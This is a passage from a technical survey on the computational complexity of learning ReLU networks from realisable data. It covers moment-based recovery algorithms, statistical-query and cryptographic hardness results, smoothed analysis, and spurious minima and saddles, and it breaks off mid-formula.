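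They show that the disturbance is small if all parts of an input are nearly parallel and few of them lie close to the teacher's boundary. They expect image patches to meet the second condition, but the first is strict. For parts of length 1 that lie within an angle ρ of their average, the proof requires 4(1 − cos ρ) to be smaller than a quantity that is at most 1/p for a filter with p weights. For a 5-by-5 filter (p = 25), ρ must therefore be below about 8 degrees. If all parts were identical, the network would compute the same function as a single ReLU, which linear programming can easily fit to realisable data. In the NP-hardness proof, by contrast, the parts of each input are at right angles.

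Training can also work where the theorem does not apply. Du and colleagues labelled MNIST images with a random filter and with a striped one. Stochastic gradient descent reached nearly zero loss in both cases, but the filter it learned often differed from the one that produced the labels. Filters halfway between the learned filter and the labelling filter also had a low loss. Du and colleagues suspect that the images vary in so few directions that different filters give nearly the same outputs on them.

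### Recovering separate weights

When every hidden unit has its own weights, the average of the label times the input reveals only a combination of the weight vectors. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, separate them by using higher moments, which are averages of the label times products of several input coordinates. On Gaussian inputs, a suitable second moment is the matrix

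c₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + cₖwₖwₖᵀ,

where the cᵢ are numbers and the wᵢ are the teacher's weight vectors, scaled to length 1. This matrix determines the k-dimensional space that contains the weight vectors, but not the vectors themselves. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) give the same matrix as the same pair turned by 45 degrees. A third-order array of such averages does determine them if they are linearly independent. For 100 inputs it has a million entries, but once the space is known, an array of k³ entries is enough, or 125 for k = 5. For plain ReLUs, the third moment is zero and the fourth has to replace it.

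These estimates give a starting point close to the teacher's weights. Near those weights, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so gradient descent converges quickly. In an experiment with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10,000 examples, training from this starting point was the fastest. Training did not converge when both layers started from random weights, but it did when only the hidden weights were random and the output weights were correct.

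The guarantee for the whole procedure requires much more than realisable data. The inputs must be Gaussian, there can be no more hidden units than input dimensions, and the weight vectors must be well-conditioned, meaning that none of them is nearly a linear combination of the others. The hidden units must also be smooth, which allows squared ReLUs but excludes plain ReLUs. The method uses new examples at every step.

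*Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to plain ReLUs, noisy labels and a training set that gradient descent can reuse. The result applies to networks whose output weights are all 1. Its bound on the number of examples grows with κ¹⁰·k⁹, where κ is the condition number of the weight matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. For κ = 2 and k = 10, this factor alone is about 10¹².

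Good conditioning is necessary for recovering weights but not for predicting labels. If two hidden units have the same weights, no amount of data can determine how the output weight is split between them, but the split does not affect the predictions. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, give a similar example to show that assuming good conditioning is avoidable. They note that all earlier algorithms for Gaussian inputs needed either well-conditioned weights or positive output weights.

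### Output weights of both signs

Output weights of different signs are a problem because moments can cancel. Consider the function

|x₁| + |x₂| − |(x₁ + x₂)/√2| − |(x₁ − x₂)/√2|,

which is a combination of eight ReLUs. Its average and its first, second and third moments are all zero on Gaussian inputs, as they would be if the labels were zero. Only the fourth moment reveals that the function depends on x₁ and x₂.

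Chen and colleagues get around the cancellation by keeping only examples with very large positive or negative labels. If the network's output cannot change too steeply, a large label requires an input that is unusually large along the few directions the network depends on. In all other directions, the remaining inputs are still Gaussian. Comparing the spread in different directions therefore reveals one relevant direction, and a more elaborate version of the method finds the rest. The algorithm then searches exhaustively among networks that depend only on these directions.

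This works for ReLU networks of any depth. The running time grows only quadratically with the number of inputs, but exponentially with the size of the network and 1/ε. If the first layer depends on k directions, the network has S hidden units, and the product of the weight matrices' norms is constant, the exponent is of order k³S²/ε² + kS³. For k = S = 3 and ε = 0.1, this is about 24,000, ignoring the hidden constant.

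Besides Gaussian inputs, the method needs a bound on how steep the network's output is. Some such bound is unavoidable, and Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give a simple reason. The function

max(0, u·x) + max(0, v·x) − max(0, (u + v)·x)

is zero unless u·x and v·x have different signs. If u and v are 0.01 degrees apart, this happens for one Gaussian input in 18,000. Scaling up the weights can make the function as large as we like on those few inputs, but a learner that has not seen any of them cannot tell it from zero. Positive output weights cannot cancel in this way.

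For networks with one hidden layer, *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first algorithm that is polynomial in the number of inputs d and in 1/ε for any constant number k of hidden units. Chen and Narayanan (2023), in *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, then simplified it and reduced the running time to

(dkR/ε)^O(k²),

where R is a bound on the sum of the absolute output weights. They estimate moments up to order 2k² + 2 and use a random direction g to turn each one into a matrix. In these matrices, the hidden unit with weights uᵢ is multiplied by different powers of zᵢ = (uᵢ·g)². By combining the matrices, we can therefore multiply each unit by any polynomial in zᵢ of moderate degree. A suitable polynomial isolates a cluster of similar units. If two units have z = 0.1 and 0.2 and a third has z = 0.8, then

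p(z) = 1 − (z − 0.1)(z − 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.6)

is 1 for the first two and 0 for the third. The denominator contains only distances between the cluster and the other unit, so the coefficients stay moderate even if the units within the cluster are almost identical. This is why the algorithm needs no assumption about conditioning. It then tries many combinations of directions and output weights, and tests them on new examples.

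Diakonikolas and Kane improved the running time to (dk/ε)^O(k) for R = 1. For d = 100, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, with the hidden constants set to 1, lowering the exponent from k² to k reduces the number of steps from about 2 × 10³¹ to about 3 × 10¹⁰. The predictor is no longer a ReLU network, so the algorithm is improper. An exponent linear in k is nearly the best possible for methods that use only averages of the label times a function of the input, such as gradient descent on the squared loss.

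### Positive output weights

If all output weights are positive, the second moment cannot cancel, and researchers have made more progress. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020) gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when k is at most about √(log d), which allows about four hidden units for a million input dimensions. Later algorithms were faster but still took more than polynomial time in k or in 1/ε. Zheng's paper, discussed earlier, and *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) both removed this limit in October 2026. Their algorithms run in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε and require no assumption about the angles between the weight vectors.

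Diakonikolas and colleagues begin by removing the linear part of the function. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, what remains is a sum of absolute values,

½·(β₁|w₁·x| + … + βₖ|wₖ·x|),

where the βᵢ are the positive output weights. They then choose a random vector u, the probe, and estimate a matrix in which hidden unit i has the weight βᵢ·|wᵢ·u|^(2p). A large p amplifies small differences. If one unit is twice as well aligned with the probe as another, its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large for p = 5 and equal βᵢ. The matrix's main direction is then close to that unit's weight vector, or to a group of similar ones. Repeating this with many probes gives a list that contains a rough estimate for every unit with a significant output weight.

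With ordinary random probes, the estimation errors grow too quickly with p. Using probes with complex coordinates solves this problem. One source of error is proportional to the sum of the squares of the probe's coordinates. For 10,000 real Gaussian coordinates, this sum is about 10,000. For complex coordinates, the squares mostly cancel, and the magnitude of the sum is typically about 280.

The algorithm then improves the estimates in rounds. In each round it selects examples for which the remaining errors are easier to detect, computes many corrected directions, and discards those that are far from every hidden unit or duplicate another direction. At most k directions remain, and the largest error shrinks by a constant factor. Finally, a convex regression finds the output weights, giving a predictor that is a linear function plus at most k absolute values. Zheng's algorithm instead returns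 a network of at most k + min(k, d) ReLUs with positive output weights if the average labels come from a network of the assumed kind.

The table lists what each result assumes in addition to realisable data. Several of them also tolerate independent noise in the labels.

| Result | Network | Inputs | Other assumptions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brutzkus and Globerson | k ReLUs with one filter, no overlap | Gaussian | Unlimited data, random start | About 1/ε² gradient steps |
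| Du and colleagues | k ReLUs with one filter | Evenly spread, few near the teacher's boundary | Nearly parallel parts, start near the teacher | Gradient steps proportional to log(1/ε) |
| Zhong and colleagues | k ≤ d smooth units, such as squared ReLUs | Gaussian | Well-conditioned weights, no noise, new data at each step | Polynomial |
| Zhang and colleagues | k ReLUs, output weights 1 | Gaussian | Well-conditioned weights, start from moments | Polynomial |
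| Chen and colleagues | ReLUs, any depth | Gaussian | Bounded steepness and weight norms, no thresholds | Quadratic in d, exponential in network size and 1/ε |
| Chen and Narayanan | k ReLUs, one hidden layer | Gaussian | Total output weight at most R, no thresholds | (dkR/ε)^O(k²) |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | k ReLUs, one hidden layer | Gaussian | Total output weight at most 1, no thresholds | (dk/ε)^O(k) |
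| Diakonikolas and colleagues; Zheng | k ReLUs, one hidden layer | Gaussian | Positive output weights, no thresholds | Polynomial in d, k and 1/ε |

All but one of these results need Gaussian inputs, which do not resemble real data such as images. The exception assumes a single filter and nearly parallel parts.

The output weights no longer have to be positive if the learner can choose inputs and ask for the teacher's output on them. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this setting that allows thresholds and output weights of both signs, with error measured on Gaussian inputs. Such queries are possible when someone wants to copy a network they can run, but not when the labels come from a fixed data set. For random Gaussian examples, it is still open whether an algorithm can learn ReLU networks with output weights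 of both signs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, even without thresholds.

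## Hardness for realisable data with well-behaved inputs

Almost every fast algorithm for Gaussian inputs makes a further assumption about the network. Lower bounds show that realisable labels and simple inputs are not enough by themselves. Some are unconditional but apply only to algorithms that work with averages over the data. Others cover every efficient algorithm but depend on cryptographic assumptions.

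### Statistical queries and parities

Kearns introduced statistical queries to design learners that tolerate wrong labels. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the average of φ over the data. Averaging φ over about 1/τ² random examples gives an answer this accurate, so τ = 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. If labels are 1 or −1 and random noise flips 20% of them, the average of the label times a function of the input shrinks to 60% of its value, and the learner can correct for this. Kearns proved that every class with an efficient SQ learner also has an efficient learner for data with random label noise.

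Parities are the standard example of a class that SQ algorithms cannot learn. Let the inputs be n independent fair coin flips, and let S be an unknown subset of the positions. The parity χ_S(x) is −1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1, and 1 otherwise. A small ReLU network can compute it. For three bits with sum s, the expression

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3, and a linear output turns these values into 1 and −1. In general, n hidden units are enough, so the data are realisable for a network with one hidden layer.

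Two different parities χ_S and χ_T are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits in exactly one of S and T, and this parity is 1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half.

Now consider any query φ. Since y is 1 or −1, we can write

φ(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y, where a(x) = [φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)]/2 and b(x) = [φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)]/2.

The average of a(x) does not depend on S, so the hidden subset affects the query's true value only through the correlation E[b·χ_S]. The 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so the squared correlations sum over all subsets S to E[b²], which is at most 1. Fewer than 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, the average of a(x) is a permitted answer, so a learner that receives it can rule out fewer than 1/τ² parities.

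For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 parities. With τ = 0.01, each query rules out fewer than 10,000, so after 104 queries at least 8,576 candidates remain. No predictor can have an error below ¼ on two of them, because any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. The learner therefore needs at least 105 queries, which is no obstacle in practice, but for n = 100 the same calculation gives about 10²⁶ queries. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) expresses this as parities having a statistical query dimension of 2ⁿ.

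A different kind of algorithm learns parities easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2. If the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have an odd, an even and an even number of ones in S, the equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 (mod 2).

The solution is S = {2, 3}. Gaussian elimination solves such systems in about n³ steps, and slightly more than n random examples usually determine S. The bound therefore applies to algorithms that use averages and does not show that parities are hard to learn in general. But elimination needs exact labels, and *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) calls it extremely brittle to noise. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the chance that 100 random equations are all correct is about 1 in 38,000. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem* notes that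 no efficient algorithm for noisy parities was known.

### How well gradient descent fits the model

For a network h with a weight θ, the gradient of the squared loss is

2·E[h(x)·∂h/∂θ] − 2·E[y·∂h/∂θ].

The first average does not involve the labels. The second is a correlational query, meaning the average of the label times a function of the input. Suppose the labels come from a parity of 100 bits and the derivative never exceeds 1. The squares of this average sum to at most 1 over all 2¹⁰⁰ parities, so its typical size is at most 2⁻⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁵. The sampling error of any feasible data set is far larger. Training therefore follows almost the same path whichever parity produced the labels, and a larger network does not help. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) likewise concludes that gradient methods with approximate gradients cannot learn parities.

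Stochastic gradient descent does not quite fit the SQ model, because it computes its steps from single examples or small batches. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that this difference matters in principle, because with a suitably designed network and starting point, the algorithm can imitate any polynomial-time learner, including Gaussian elimination. An unconditional lower bound for all versions of stochastic gradient descent would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Nobody trains ordinary networks from such starting points, so SQ bounds are still good evidence of the limits of standard training, though not proof.

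Using an example twice also takes gradient descent beyond correlational queries, as *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) illustrates with a single unit σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0. If we keep only the part of the gradient that involves the label, a first step of size η gives w = η·σ′(0)·y·x. A second step on the same example adds

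η·y·σ′(η·σ′(0)·y·|x|²)·x.

The label now also appears inside σ′, so the update can depend on y² and higher powers.

For labels of 1 and −1 this makes no difference, because y² is always 1 and the formula for φ turns every query into a correlational one. For real-valued labels the difference can be large. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the label is the product of five unknown coordinates out of 100. The 75 million possible products are uncorrelated with each other, so they are hard to tell apart with correlational queries. But the average of y²xᵢ² is 3 if xᵢ is one of the five factors and 1 otherwise, so 100 general queries reveal the factors (with large values capped to keep the queries bounded). A correlational lower bound therefore applies to gradient descent on the squared loss with fresh data, but not necessarily to other methods based on averages.

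### Simple targets and simple inputs

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, gives evidence that neither a well-behaved target network nor a well-behaved input distribution is enough on its own to guarantee that networks can be learned.

The first result concerns a single fixed target network that adds up several ReLUs and clips the sum to [0, 1]. Its weight vectors, the columns of a matrix W\*, need only be linearly independent. A learner could return this network without looking at the data, so a lower bound has to restrict the learner. Shamir considers algorithms whose predictions stay the same if we apply an invertible linear transformation to all inputs. Gradient descent has this property if we first whiten the inputs, transforming them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

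Suppose that such an algorithm could learn the fixed network on every input distribution. For any other weight matrix W of the same kind, there is an invertible matrix M with W = MᵀW\*. The fixed network then gives the input Mx the same label that the other network gives x. Since the transformation does not affect the algorithm, it could also learn the other network, and therefore all networks of this kind on all distributions. This would contradict the hardness of learning intersections of halfspaces. (Shamir states the theorem for any growing number of hidden units, but the K-SAT result it uses needs slightly more than log n halfspaces.)

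The second result fixes a smooth input distribution, such as a Gaussian, and uses targets that are periodic along an unknown direction. Suppose that both teacher and student have the form cos(2π·w·x), with Gaussian inputs and weight vectors w\* and w. Unless either vector is close to 0, the squared loss is very nearly

1 − e^(−2π²|w − w\*|²) − e^(−2π²|w + w\*|²).

At a distance of ½ from w\*, the loss is about 0.993. At a distance of 1, it is within three billionths of 1. If w\* has length 2√2 in 100 dimensions, a random starting point of the same length has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵ of being within a distance of 1 of w\* or −w\*. The loss has no spurious local minimum, since its only critical points are a maximum at 0 and the two perfect solutions w\* and −w\*, but the surface between them is so flat that gradient descent barely moves.

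Shamir proves that the same happens for other periodic functions and for any student trained with the squared loss. The variance of the gradient over random directions of w\* is exponentially small in min(d, |w\*|²), where d is the number of inputs. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce a periodic zigzag on any bounded region, but needs more units as the region or |w\*| grows.

This result covers only gradient methods. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends the hardness to all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that a continuous version of LWE is hard. However, the proof lets an adversary alter the labels slightly, so the data are no longer exactly realisable.

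### Networks with one hidden layer

In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) found a family of hard-to-learn functions that small networks with one hidden layer compute exactly. Each function adds up an unknown subset of the inputs and applies a wave built from sigmoids or ReLUs to the sum. This is similar to a parity function, which depends on the sum of a subset of bits. For n inputs and sigmoids of steepness s, the network needs about s√n hidden units, up to a logarithmic factor. The inputs can be drawn independently from any logconcave distribution with unit variance, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on an interval.

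Song and colleagues prove that an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries if the query functions are not too steep and the answers are only about as accurate as averages over s²n examples. For s = 1 and n = 1,000, this corresponds to an error of about 0.016 for a query that is true half the time, ignoring constants. An average over 100,000 examples is ten times as accurate, so the theorem does not cover it. Goel and colleagues therefore object that the result cannot rule out gradient descent with large batches. In experiments by Song and colleagues, however, stochastic gradient descent failed once s√n passed a threshold, and the trained network predicted no better than a constant.

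Two independent papers removed the limit on accuracy in June 2020, using Gaussian inputs and labels without noise. Goel and colleagues build a function from q unknown coordinates and 2^q ReLUs. For q = 2, it is

max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) + max(0, −(x₁ + x₂)/√2) − max(0, (x₁ − x₂)/√2) − max(0, −(x₁ − x₂)/√2).

Reversing the sign of x₁ or x₂ changes the sign of the whole function. The general construction has this property for each of its q coordinates. Two functions based on different sets of q coordinates are therefore uncorrelated. Some coordinate belongs to only one of the sets, and reversing its sign changes the sign of one function but not the other, so their product changes sign. The Gaussian distribution is symmetric in each coordinate, so the product averages to zero.

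The counting argument for parities now carries over to correlational queries, provided that the functions are not too close to zero, which Goel and colleagues prove separately. The family has about 3.9 million members with 100 inputs and 16 hidden units, and about 1.7 × 10¹³ with 100 inputs and 1,024 hidden units. Learning a network with n inputs and k hidden units takes n^(c·log k) correlational queries for some constant c > 0, even if the tolerance is as small as n^(−c·log k). If k grows with n, the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial in n.

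Goel and colleagues also obtain a bound for general queries by changing the labels. Each label is either 1 or −1, and the network's output, squashed into the range from −1 to 1, determines only the probability of each value. With two-valued labels, general queries have no advantage over correlational ones. But because the labels are random, this bound does not apply to realisable data.

The other paper, *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, proves a stronger correlational bound. For some constant c > 0, an algorithm needs either answers accurate to n^(−ck) or about 2^(nᶜ) queries to reach a small constant error. The exponent in the accuracy now contains k, the number of hidden units, rather than log k. Simulating one query of that accuracy takes about n^(2ck) examples.

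The construction starts with a function of two variables that combines 2k ReLUs so that its first k − 1 moments vanish. The combination of eight ReLUs in the previous section is an example with k = 4. The proof then places this function in a random plane of the n-dimensional input space. Two random planes are almost perpendicular, and the correlation between the two resulting functions is about the k-th power of the cosines between directions in the two planes. In 10,000 dimensions, these cosines are typically about 0.01, so for k = 4 the correlation is of order 10⁻⁸. The space has room for exponentially many planes that are almost perpendicular to one another, and learning the function requires finding the right one.

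These cancellations need output weights of both signs. The polynomial-time algorithms of October 2026 for positive output weights therefore do not contradict either bound.

### Lower bounds for every efficient algorithm

Daniely and Vardi proved the first hardness result for realisable labels and Gaussian inputs that covers all polynomial-time algorithms, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. The result holds for networks with n^ε hidden units, for any constant ε > 0, and three layers of ReLUs, the last of which is a single output unit.

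Their distribution-free proof labels sets of k seed positions with the generator's output bits. A learner for a fixed distribution may fail on such special inputs, so the new proof has to make them look like typical draws from that distribution. It represents each set by k blocks of n bits, each with a single 0 marking one position. If all bits are drawn independently, each being 0 with probability 1/n, a block contains exactly one 0 with probability about 37%. For k = 5, about one input in 150 therefore represents a set of positions. The proof replaces each of these inputs with the next set from the generator and its label, and gives all other inputs a fixed label. The replacement does not change the distribution, because the generator's sets are random as well. An accurate learner must also do well on these inputs, so it could be used to distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

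This already shows that networks with two layers of ReLUs, counting the output unit, are hard to learn on independent but biased bits. For Gaussian inputs, each coordinate represents a bit, 0 if it is below a cutoff and 1 otherwise, and the network needs another layer to recover the bits.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, removed one of these layers. They proved that a polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers and a linear output on Gaussian inputs would solve Learning with Rounding in slightly more than polynomial time.

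Their starting point is Daniely and Vardi's method for turning a hard function f of random bits into a function of Gaussian inputs. Given an example (x, f(x)), draw the absolute value of a Gaussian number for each coordinate, and attach a plus sign if the bit is 1 and a minus sign if it is 0. The result z is exactly Gaussian, and its signs reveal x. But f(x) jumps when a coordinate of z crosses 0, whereas a ReLU network with moderate weights is continuous. The construction therefore uses two auxiliary functions, each made of a few ReLUs:

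- N₁(t) rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from −δ to δ, and is constant outside this range.
- N₂(t) is 1 for |t| ≤ δ, falls to 0 at |t| = 2δ, and stays at 0 beyond.

The new target is

F(z) = max(0, f(N₁(z₁), …, N₁(zₙ)) − N₂(z₁) − … − N₂(zₙ)).

Let f be 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and let δ = 0.1. For z = (0.8, −0.5), N₁ gives the bits 1 and 0, N₂ is 0 for both coordinates, and F = 1. For z = (0.8, 0.05), N₁ gives 1 and 0.75, which is not a valid pair of bits, but N₂ is 1 for the second coordinate, which makes F = 0. For z = (0.8, −0.15), N₁ gives the correct bits, but N₂ is ½ for the second coordinate, so F = ½. In all cases F(z) equals max(0, f(x) − N₂(z₁) − … − N₂(zₙ)), so we can compute the new label from the old one without knowing f. With 100 inputs and δ = 0.0001, fewer than 2% of the labels differ from f(x).

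This method adds two layers to the network for f, one for N₁ and N₂ and one for the outer maximum. Chen and colleagues avoid the second layer by choosing functions f that depend only on a weighted sum with few possible values. For parities, this sum counts the ones in S. For Learning with Rounding, it is the sum involving the secret list. If all numbers lie between 0 and 19 and there are 100 inputs, this sum takes at most 36,101 values, and the Gaussian range is cut into 20 equally likely intervals instead of two. The network contains a group of ReLUs for each possible value t. The group must output 0 if the sum is a different whole number or if some coordinate lies too close to a cutoff. Otherwise, it outputs a known multiple of the label for t. A single layer can then look up the label and check the coordinates.

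To make one layer do both, Chen and colleagues use a cancellation. For any function ψ of two numbers s₁ and s₂,

ψ(s₁, s₂) − ψ(1, s₂) − ψ(s₁, 1) + ψ(1, 1)

is 0 whenever s₁ or s₂ is 1. If the sᵢ are the values N₂(zᵢ), the expression vanishes when a coordinate is too close to a cutoff. With n coordinates, the full version would have 2ⁿ terms. Chen and colleagues use a shorter one that works as long as at most m coordinates are too close at once, and they choose δ so small that more almost never occur. The network then has a size of about n to a power proportional to m, where m grows very slowly with n. Adding irrelevant inputs makes this polynomial in the number of inputs. Because of this padding, the proof needs Learning with Rounding to be hard even for algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time. It also needs hardness for small moduli and any polynomial number of examples,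 which nobody has derived from LWE.

The same construction gives the first lower bound for general SQ algorithms on realisable ReLU networks, and the bound needs no assumption. An argument by Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had led researchers to doubt that such a bound was possible. If any two functions in a finite class differ on almost every input, a single pair (x, y) identifies the function, so each query can retrieve one binary digit of the function's number in a list. Twenty queries are enough for a million functions, even with a tolerance of ¼. Computing such a query may take a very long time, but the SQ model counts only the number of queries. This method fails on the networks of Chen and colleagues because any two of those networks agree on a substantial share of inputs.

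Chen and colleagues prove the SQ bound twice, once using parities and once using Learning with Rounding. They point out that the parity version is less convincing, because a learner can keep only the examples whose coordinates are far enough from 0, read off the bits and use Gaussian elimination. No similar shortcut is known for the Learning with Rounding version.

Networks with one hidden layer are easy to learn if the learner can query the teacher's output on inputs it chooses. But Chen and colleagues show that, if LWE is hard, no polynomial-time learner succeeds even with such queries for ReLU networks with a larger constant number of layers.

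*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) comes close to proving hardness for realisable data with Gaussian inputs. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer networks of polynomial size from such inputs if the labels contain Gaussian noise, even when the noise is polynomially small. Such noise rules out methods that need exact labels, as noise does when learning parities.

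### Small random changes to the weights

The hard networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so a small random change might make them easy to learn. Smoothed analysis tests this idea. An adversary chooses the weights, and then independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ is added to every weight and threshold. The learner must succeed with high probability on the changed network, and its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with 1/τ.

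Adding random noise to the weights does help when the network has one hidden layer and the inputs are Gaussian. Daniely and colleagues cite an algorithm by Pranjal Awasthi, Alex Tang and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan that learns such networks in polynomial time if the weight matrix is well-conditioned, and the noise almost always makes it well-conditioned. The correlational lower bounds therefore depend on special arrangements of the weights.

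However, Daniely and colleagues prove that if local pseudorandom generators exist, networks with three layers of ReLUs (again counting the output unit) remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs even after the noise is added. Assuming that all weight matrices are well-conditioned is therefore not enough to make these networks easy to learn.

Their proof builds a safety margin into the network. The output unit starts from a threshold term of 1 and subtracts the outputs of several groups of units. One group detects when the generator's bit is 1, another detects inputs that do not represent a set of positions, and a third detects coordinates too close to the cutoff. Except on borderline inputs, every unit that should stay inactive has a weighted sum of at most −1, and every group that should respond has at least one unit with a sum of 2 or more. If the noise is small enough, it changes these sums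 by at most ½ and each weight by at most 0.1. Inactive units therefore remain inactive, and a unit with a sum of 2 or more still outputs at least 1.5. The output unit subtracts at least 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for that unit, which exceeds the threshold term of at most 1.1, so the label is 0. If no unit responds, the label is the changed threshold term. The reduction can therefore produce the labels without knowing the secret weights.

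The noise in this argument has to be polynomially small, so larger random changes might still make learning easier. For two layers of ReLUs, Daniely and colleagues start with inputs made of d independent bits, each 0 with probability 1/√d, and add small Gaussian noise to the bits as well as the weights. Learning remains hard under the same assumption.

The table counts every layer of ReLUs or sigmoids, including a ReLU at the output. All bounds except the last hold for realisable labels.

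| Result | Layers | Hidden units | Inputs | Algorithms covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 1 | At most n | Uniform bits | SQ | None |
| Shamir, periodic targets | 1, on a bounded region | More for faster oscillation | Gaussian and other smooth distributions | Gradient methods, squared loss | None |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | About s√n | Independent, logconcave | SQ with limited steepness and accuracy | None |
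| Goel and colleagues | 1 | Any growing number | Gaussian | Correlational SQ | None |
| *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* | 1 | Any growing number | Gaussian | Correlational SQ | None |
| Daniely and Vardi | 2 | n^ε | Independent biased bits | All polynomial-time | Local generators |
| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | n^ε | Gaussian | All polynomial-time | Local generators |
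| Chen and colleagues | 1 | Polynomial | Uniform bits | All polynomial-time | Learning with Rounding |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Polynomial | Gaussian | SQ | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Polynomial | Gaussian | All polynomial-time | Learning with Rounding |
| Daniely and colleagues | 2, noisy weights | Polynomial | Biased bits plus noise | All polynomial-time | Local generators |
| Daniely and colleagues | 3, noisy weights | Polynomial | Gaussian | All polynomial-time | Local generators |
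| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | 1 | Polynomial | Gaussian | All polynomial-time | Standard cryptographic assumptions, slightly noisy labels |

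## Local minima and saddle points when a perfect fit exists

If training on realisable data stops at a positive loss, the algorithm has not found the best weights, but we cannot tell why from the loss alone. Gradient descent may have reached a point where no small step lowers the loss, or a region so flat that it hardly moves. To find out which, theorists study the loss as a function of the weights, usually for Gaussian inputs and unlimited data.

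### Spurious minima and flat saddles

Take half the average squared error as the loss. Suppose there is a single Gaussian input x, the teacher is max(0, x), and the student is o·max(0, a·x) with two weights, a and o. Averaging over positive and negative x separately gives

L = ¼(1 − o·a)² if a ≥ 0, and L = ¼(1 + o²a²) if a < 0.

The student fits perfectly whenever a is positive and o·a = 1. The point a = −1, o = 0 is a spurious local minimum with loss ¼. Small changes keep a negative, so the loss is ¼(1 + o²a²), which is never below ¼. The unit then responds only to negative inputs, where the teacher outputs 0, so the best it can do is contribute nothing. Moving a from −1 to 1 while o stays at 0, and then raising o to 1, reaches a perfect fit without ever increasing the loss. Gradient descent does not take this path, because the gradient at the minimum is zero. This example is a variant of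 one in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026).

The gradient is also zero at a = o = 0, but this point is a saddle. Raising both weights to a small t lowers the loss to ¼(1 − t²)², while setting a = t and o = −t raises it to ¼(1 + t²)².

Saddles differ in how flat they are. By the definition in Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, a saddle has order at least p if moving a small distance r away from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(p+1). The saddle above has order 1. For a higher order, consider the loss

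½(1 − w₁·w₂·…·w_N)².

If all N weights equal a small t, the loss is about ½ − tᴺ. The saddle at 0 has order N − 1. If gradient descent starts with all weights at 0.1 and uses a step size of 0.1, it takes about 30 steps to raise them to 0.9 when N = 2 and about 125 million when N = 10.

### Spurious minima with an orthonormal teacher

Several theorists had hoped to prove that small ReLU networks have no spurious minima on Gaussian inputs. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious minima exist even when the teacher is a sum of k ReLUs with orthonormal weight vectors. The student is also a sum of k ReLUs, and training adjusts only its hidden weights. The result holds for every k from 6 to 20. For smaller k, gradient descent always seemed to find a perfect fit.

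Nobody knows a formula for these minima, so Safran and Shamir let gradient descent find a candidate and then proved that a true minimum lies next to it. Suppose that at the candidate the gradient has length at most ε, the loss curves upwards in every direction with curvature at least λ, and B bounds the third derivatives nearby. At a distance t in any direction, the loss is then higher than at the candidate by at least

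−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

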